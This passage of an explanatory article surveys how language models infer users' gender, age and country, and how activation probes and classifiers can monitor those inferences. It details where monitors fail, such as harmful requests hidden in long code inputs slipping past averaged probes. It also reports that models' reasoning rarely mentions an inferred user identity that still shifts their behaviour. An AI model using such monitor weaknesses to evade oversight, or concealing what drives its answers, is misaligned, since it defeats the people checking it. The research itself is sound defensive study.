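| 10% | 68% | 74% | 46% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 75% | 80% | 78% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Always the largest group | 43% | 66% | 40% |

Accuracy for country rises quickly over the first quarter of the history and slowly after that. Accuracy for gender is nearly flat from the 15% mark on. Accuracy for age rises until about the halfway point and then stays near 52%, except for a drop to 43% at the 65% mark, from which it recovers at the next step.

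Accuracy for Brazilian users also fell, from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it. A longer history contains everything that a shorter one does, so these drops must come from how Llama handled the prompts. The curves therefore give a lower limit on what can be inferred from the text at each point.

According to the paper, most of the signal for gender and country is present in the first 5% of a user's history. For gender, that signal is rather small. Always answering "male" would be right 66% of the time. Accuracy is about seven points above that baseline with the first 5% of the history and about ten points above it with the full history. Llama also tended to answer "male". With the full history, it was right about 89% of the men and 50% of the women.

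Llama's tendency to predict male makes the inference look early for men, as with the probes that default to male. Zaman and Garimella measured how much of each user's history Llama had read when its gender prediction became correct and stayed correct. The median was 5% for men, the smallest share they tested, and 20% for women. The figure for women excludes the half whom Llama still misclassified at the end.

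The donors sent roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5% of a history is several dozen messages for the average donor but only one for someone who sent 20. The curves therefore can't show how many messages an inference needs. Plotting accuracy against the number of messages or tokens would show this.

The researchers also trained a conventional classifier on word frequencies, topics and stylistic features, using the full histories. Llama's weighted F1, which counts larger groups more heavily, was well above the classifier's for country (0.86 against 0.52) and gender (0.76 against 0.64), but barely above it for age (0.51 against 0.48). Garg's word counts, by contrast, identified both the age and the gender of role-played users more than 90% of the time. The two studies' results are only roughly comparable, because the measures differ and Zaman and Garimella had removed explicit statements,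 but such a large gap is hard to attribute to those differences alone.

This experiment measures what Llama can infer about the user from their messages when asked. Like an elicitation suffix, the question prompts Llama to consider the user's identity, and the written reasoning gives it many more tokens in which to combine clues. The experiment did not read activations, so the curves don't show what Llama represents unprompted.

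### A guess from a single question

Some models will guess who a user is from a single question. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic cues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked for the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. In the paper's example, the model describes the person asking about cruises as a wealthy, educated white woman from a city.

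GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Qwen2.5-72B named an education level for over 95% of the questions but rarely a gender or race. Most guesses were "white", "urban", "high" status and "high" education. Gender guesses varied more. Llama-3.3-70B, which Zaman and Garimella used, guessed "male" for 105 questions and "female" for 64, but Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed "female" more often.

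These rates measure willingness to guess. There is no right answer to score against, and an instruction to abstain removed most of the guesses.

Panda and colleagues also tested whether a model's guess about gender affects its ordinary replies. They compared each model's reply to the bare question with its replies when told that the user was a man or a woman. In the three models they report, the plain reply was slightly more similar to the one written for the gender the model had guessed, which they interpret as silent personalization. However, this pattern could appear even if the plain reply involved no guess about gender. A model may comment when a user defies a stereotype, such as a man asking about a job in childcare, and such comments would make that reply less like the plain one.

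### Why simulated users are easier to read

Language models can sometimes infer traits of real people from a few hundred words. The 2024 forum post *Language Models Model Us* reported that GPT-3.5 identified a writer's gender from about 300 words of a dating profile with 86% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. Excluding profiles with gendered words lowered that accuracy by only two points. The model also beat the baseline on education (79% against 56%), ethnicity (82% against 60%) and, by a smaller margin, age (66% against 53%). For sexual orientation, its 67% accuracy was far below the 93% baseline.

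GPT-3.5 is a much weaker model than Kimi K2.6, whose accuracy for gender on PRISM was 59%, so the kind of text must matter a great deal. People write dating profiles to describe themselves, but GPT-3.5's accuracy for gender was still 80% on student essays about set topics. This may be because an essay is a long sample of one person's prose, while a chatbot user may type only a line or two.

Role-played users' messages are closer to dating profiles than to PRISM conversations in how much they reveal about the user, because the model writing them is told only to be, say, an older adult and has nothing else about the person to convey. *Language Models Model Us* recounts that GPT-4 identified the assigned trait from Chen and colleagues' conversations 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

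Simulated users also tend to give more detail at once than real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two in customer-service conversations. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15.3% of human turns, and simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start. The service agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. These tasks involve order numbers more than age or gender, but a simulator that gives all its information at the start would put its demographic cues in the first message too.

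In real conversations, the cues are also less reliable. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had Llama-3.3-70B list lasting facts about 47 real users and 30 simulated ones, and asked three people to check the lists. The checkers judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be problematic, although they agreed with one another only modestly. Of the facts they were unsure about, 54% overgeneralized, as when one request for a translation became "is learning French". Another 16% confused the task with the user. In one case, Llama concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. Simulated users have little reason to write in somebody else's voice.

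Synthetic conversations therefore support only part of the claim that a user model forms after one message. One clear cue can be enough, since an emoji or a first name shifts a probe's reading by the end of the same message, and should do so for real users too. But first messages contain such cues far less often in real conversations than in the synthetic data. Without a cue, a probe still outputs a label, which is mostly its default. When real people tried TalkTuner, its average accuracy started at only about 55% and improved as they kept typing, though they could see the estimates and may have adjusted their wording.

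## Where a monitor should read, and what it can conclude

A company that wants to display or check a chatbot's guesses about its users must choose where in the conversation to read them. The choice matters for safety as well as for dashboards like TalkTuner, because what a model infers about the user may affect whether it refuses a request. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026) divides what a model represents about a user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with narrower subcategories. These occupy separate small groups of directions in the model's activations, and a prompt's position along those directions predicts whether the model will refuse it.

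Holmov and colleagues found something similar at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. On 390 prompts from a collection of forbidden questions, the reading for the user's intent alone predicted refusals with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.94. A dangerous question suggests bad intent whoever asks it, so the reading may reflect the request rather than the person. The study has no text-only baseline. But when the researchers changed the represented intent and kept the request the same, the model refused less often. Changing the represented gender had little more effect than a random change. Refusal therefore depends on whatever the intent direction represents, which could still be the danger of the request.

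A monitor would have trouble identifying which trait that direction represents. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the directions for bad intent, distrust of AI, low tolerance for errors and hostility were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A monitor for bad intent would probably also flag someone who merely distrusts chatbots. The ICML study reports more separation between kinds of user, but the methods differ, and Holmov and colleagues' compression to 128 numbers may have merged directions that are distinct in the full activations.

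### Four places to read

| Reading | What it catches | What it misses | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of each user message | What the model has to hand as it begins to answer | Signals that have faded, and which word caused a guess | One weighted sum per message |
| Every token | Brief cues, and the point where a guess changes | Evidence too weak to show at any single token | One weighted sum per token |
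| Average over tokens | Evidence spread over many words, such as style | A short cue in a long text, and all timing | About the same as every token |
| During the reply | Guesses that appear only when the answer needs them | The chance to correct a guess before the answer starts | One weighted sum per generated token |

A linear probe for one attribute needs very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Explaining activations in words takes far more computation than either, because each explanation requires generating hundreds of tokens. With such a probe, saving computation is therefore a poor reason to read only one token, and the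 choice of tokens should depend on where the evidence is.

*Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of representing a writer, and averaging over tokens did best overall. The researchers used nearly 12,000 essays by 300 people to predict how pleasant and how energetic the writers felt, and how much empathy and distress they reported. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, averaging helped much more for stable traits than for passing states. Predictions of a person's average scores across all their essays correlated with the recorded scores at 0.53 with averaging and 0.32 with the last token. For single essays, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.52.

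The last token of an essay may do badly because the researchers used its final-layer activation, which mostly serves to predict the next word. Another of their models places a special separator after each text. In one version of that model, the separator did as well as averaging on single essays (both 0.59), while the last ordinary token reached 0.52. A chat model's template tokens also follow every message, so averaging may have less of an advantage there. However, none of the models tested was a chat model, and essays about feelings differ considerably from chat requests such as asking for help with a spreadsheet.

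In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which bad advice could do serious harm. They tested six ways of combining the probes' readings across tokens. Reading only the last token consistently worked poorly. The plain average and two weighted averages worked best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Taking the highest score of any token came close on one medical dataset, where particular words may have been enough to identify the high-stakes conversations.

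For user attributes, this suggests averaging across tokens to detect writing style, and reading every token to detect a single phrase such as "my husband". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that directions fitted at the last token do not carry over to other tokens, so reading every token requires a probe trained for it.

### Long inputs

Methods that work on short prompts may fail on long conversations, which can run to many thousands of tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the monitors that Google now uses on Gemini. The long tests included prompts with a harmful request hidden before, after or among large amounts of harmless code. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

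| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails because a 100-token request makes up about one part in 9,000 of such a prompt. Learned weights help, but they must add up to 1 over the whole input, and hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few very relevant ones. Taking the highest value instead produces more false alarms as the text gets longer. If a harmless text had 1,000 stretches, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the probe, the chance of a false alarm would be about 10%. With 10,000 stretches,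 it would be about 63%.

Windows are a compromise, since a cue has to persist for several tokens but doesn't have to last through the whole text. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The researchers also set their alarm thresholds on short prompts, so some of the failures may have occurred because those thresholds don't suit long ones.

Averaging a monitor's scores over a year of chat history would hide a single mention of a grandchild, though not the recurring traces of a native language. Keeping both the average and the highest score from any window would cover both cases, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

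A monitor can also collect scattered evidence by adding a question after the prompt. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a suffix asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then read the activation at the end of the suffix. This worked about as well as taking the highest value of a moving average. By the researchers' illustrative figures, the suffix added 3% to the cost of running the model, compared with 0.1% for the moving average, and it can delay the first word of the answer. A suffix may also prompt the inference it is meant to detect. This does no harm when looking for dangerous prompts, but it rules out using a suffix to monitor the guesses a model makes about users unprompted.

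### During the reply

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's newer monitor, which reads Claude's activations while Claude writes its reply. Its probe smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token can't stop a harmless answer. The researchers needed a score at every token but had only one label for each exchange, harmful or not. If two exchanges began identically and only one became harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm.

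A monitor for age should not copy that step, because a user who is 70 at the end of a conversation was also 70 at the first word, so the label is correct throughout. Before any cue about age appears, the probe's correct score is the share of 70-year-olds among all users, and ordinary training pushes the probe towards that score.

Readings taken during the reply also mix the model's guess about the user with the effects of its own words. If a model mistakes an adult for a child and writes "Great question, buddy!", the activations at later tokens will reflect those words, and the probe's confidence may rise although the user has provided no new evidence. A related method, averaging activations over each turn, suits questions about the assistant itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to track how a model's persona drifts during a conversation.

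The end of the user's message is the best of the four places to take a reading for a display that lets users correct a guess, because the assistant has not yet started its answer. Researchers who want to know which cue caused a guess need readings at every token, but they can take them afterwards on a sample of conversations.

### When half the flags are wrong

Even an accurate probe can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are minors, and a probe catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 10,000 users, it flags 450 of the 500 minors and 475 of the 9,500 adults. The share of flags that are correct is

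450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 0.49.

To catch 90% of minors and have 90% of its flags be correct, the probe could flag only about 0.5% of adults. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more minors. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, about 69% of the flags from a probe for minors would be correct, but it would miss 285 of the 500 minors. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such probes should not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user.

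OpenAI already makes a decision of this kind, though not necessarily from activations. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how ChatGPT predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction can change over time, so an account can later move from the adult version to the one for teenagers.

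Repeated checks can make a monitor's flags less reliable. If the hypothetical monitor checked everyone ten times, acted on any single flag and made independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 40% of adults (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Only about 12% of the people it flagged would be minors.

Requiring two flags probably helps only a little, because repeated readings by one probe are no more independent than the repeated mentions of Russian were. An adult who writes like a teenager in one message will probably do so in the next. If the errors were independent, 405 minors and about 24 adults would be flagged twice, and 94% of those flagged twice would be minors. Suppose instead that a second reading again flags 80% of the wrongly flagged adults and 95% of the correctly flagged minors. That leaves 380 adults and about 428 minors, so the share of correct flags rises only from 49% to 53%.

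The same limit applies to averages. If m readings have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent readings. With ρ = 0.5, twenty readings are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of readings is worth more than two. Twenty confident bars in a row on a dashboard could therefore represent very little evidence. Even this formula is generous, because it covers only random error and not a bias that affects every reading.

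Adding a different kind of check helps more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds only about 1% to computing costs. Kramár and colleagues likewise got their lowest error by sending uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, from a probe to a full language model, although the error bars were wide.

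### The user's age and the model's guess

These calculations treat the probe as a test of the user's real age. A monitor of the model's guesses is meant to detect the age the model has inferred, which may be wrong. If the model infers that a 40-year-old is a child, a text classifier that correctly reports "adult" would overrule the probe and hide the model's mistake. The second check should instead examine the model's reply, for example by comparing it with replies to users whose age is stated in the prompt.

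The training labels should also match what the monitor is meant to detect. Holmov and colleagues labelled conversations with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. In Llama, probes trained on explicit cues, such as a stated gender, reached a macro F1 of 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on the labelled conversations, compared with 0.70 for probes trained on the labelled conversations. Some of the latter probes' advantage comes from having training and test labels based on the same questions. Also, more than half of the sampled texts were adversarial prompts rather than ordinary chats. A model's direct answers can be a poor guide to what it has inferred, and a probe that predicts those answers perfectly will reproduce their errors.

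A monitor can also mistake a model's default assumptions for inferences about the user. In Holmov and colleagues' compressed space, different users' vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, and the average vector decoded as a male, European, middle-income user with no particular politics. A dashboard that displayed this profile after a user had only written "Hi" would be showing the default. Showing how far the reading has moved from its usual starting value would be less misleading.

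A separate test is needed to tell whether a model's guess about the user affects its answer. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films. The researchers compared activations at the last token of that request, in layers that patching had shown to matter. For some groups, the size of the difference correlated strongly with how much the recommendations changed (up to 0.87). Hints that the user was white produced no significant change in any model.

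The measurement requires a matched conversation without the hints, which a live monitor doesn't have. It also measures only how much the activations changed, not what the model inferred. Hints about Kwanzaa could lead the model to recommend different films because it infers that the user is Black, or because Kwanzaa came up. For some models and attributes, removing the direction associated with a group's hints reduced the change in the answer. The direction therefore affects the answer in those cases, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

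### A record of sensitive guesses

Monitoring puts users' privacy at risk. A provider usually has no reason to keep a model's activations, but a monitor translates them into a label such as "female, low income, distressed", which the provider can store, sell, or lose in a data breach. The label may be wrong, and the person may never have chosen to reveal the trait. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to profile users, and they advise against using its readings to make decisions about individuals.

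Users may have to give up more information to correct a wrong guess. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults whom ChatGPT has placed in the teenage version can verify their age through an outside company, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie video.

But the guesses already shape answers, and users currently have no way to inspect, contest or opt out of this influence, as Yan and colleagues stress. The model's written reasoning does little to reveal it. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a well-known AI researcher's identity as the user's, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Turning off a monitor would leave that influence in place and make it harder to find.

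This is a good reason to show a guess to the person it concerns, but a much weaker reason to keep it. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026), which proposes a system that writes explicit user profiles, recommends telling users that a profile exists and letting them inspect, correct and delete it. With a probe, the provider could go further and discard each reading after showing it, because a reading takes so little computation. To check for unequal treatment, the provider could run the probes on volunteers' conversations and keep only group averages.

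The case for monitoring also depends on how much the guesses affect the models' answers. In Yan and colleagues' test conversations, every user message contained a hint, and the models were choosing films, where personal taste is relevant. In the real conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, salary advice differed by only a few dollars between demographic groups once the topic was held fixed. If the influence is usually that small, occasional audits with volunteers may be enough, and continuously reading the models' guesses about everyone's gender, income and mood would be hard to justify.
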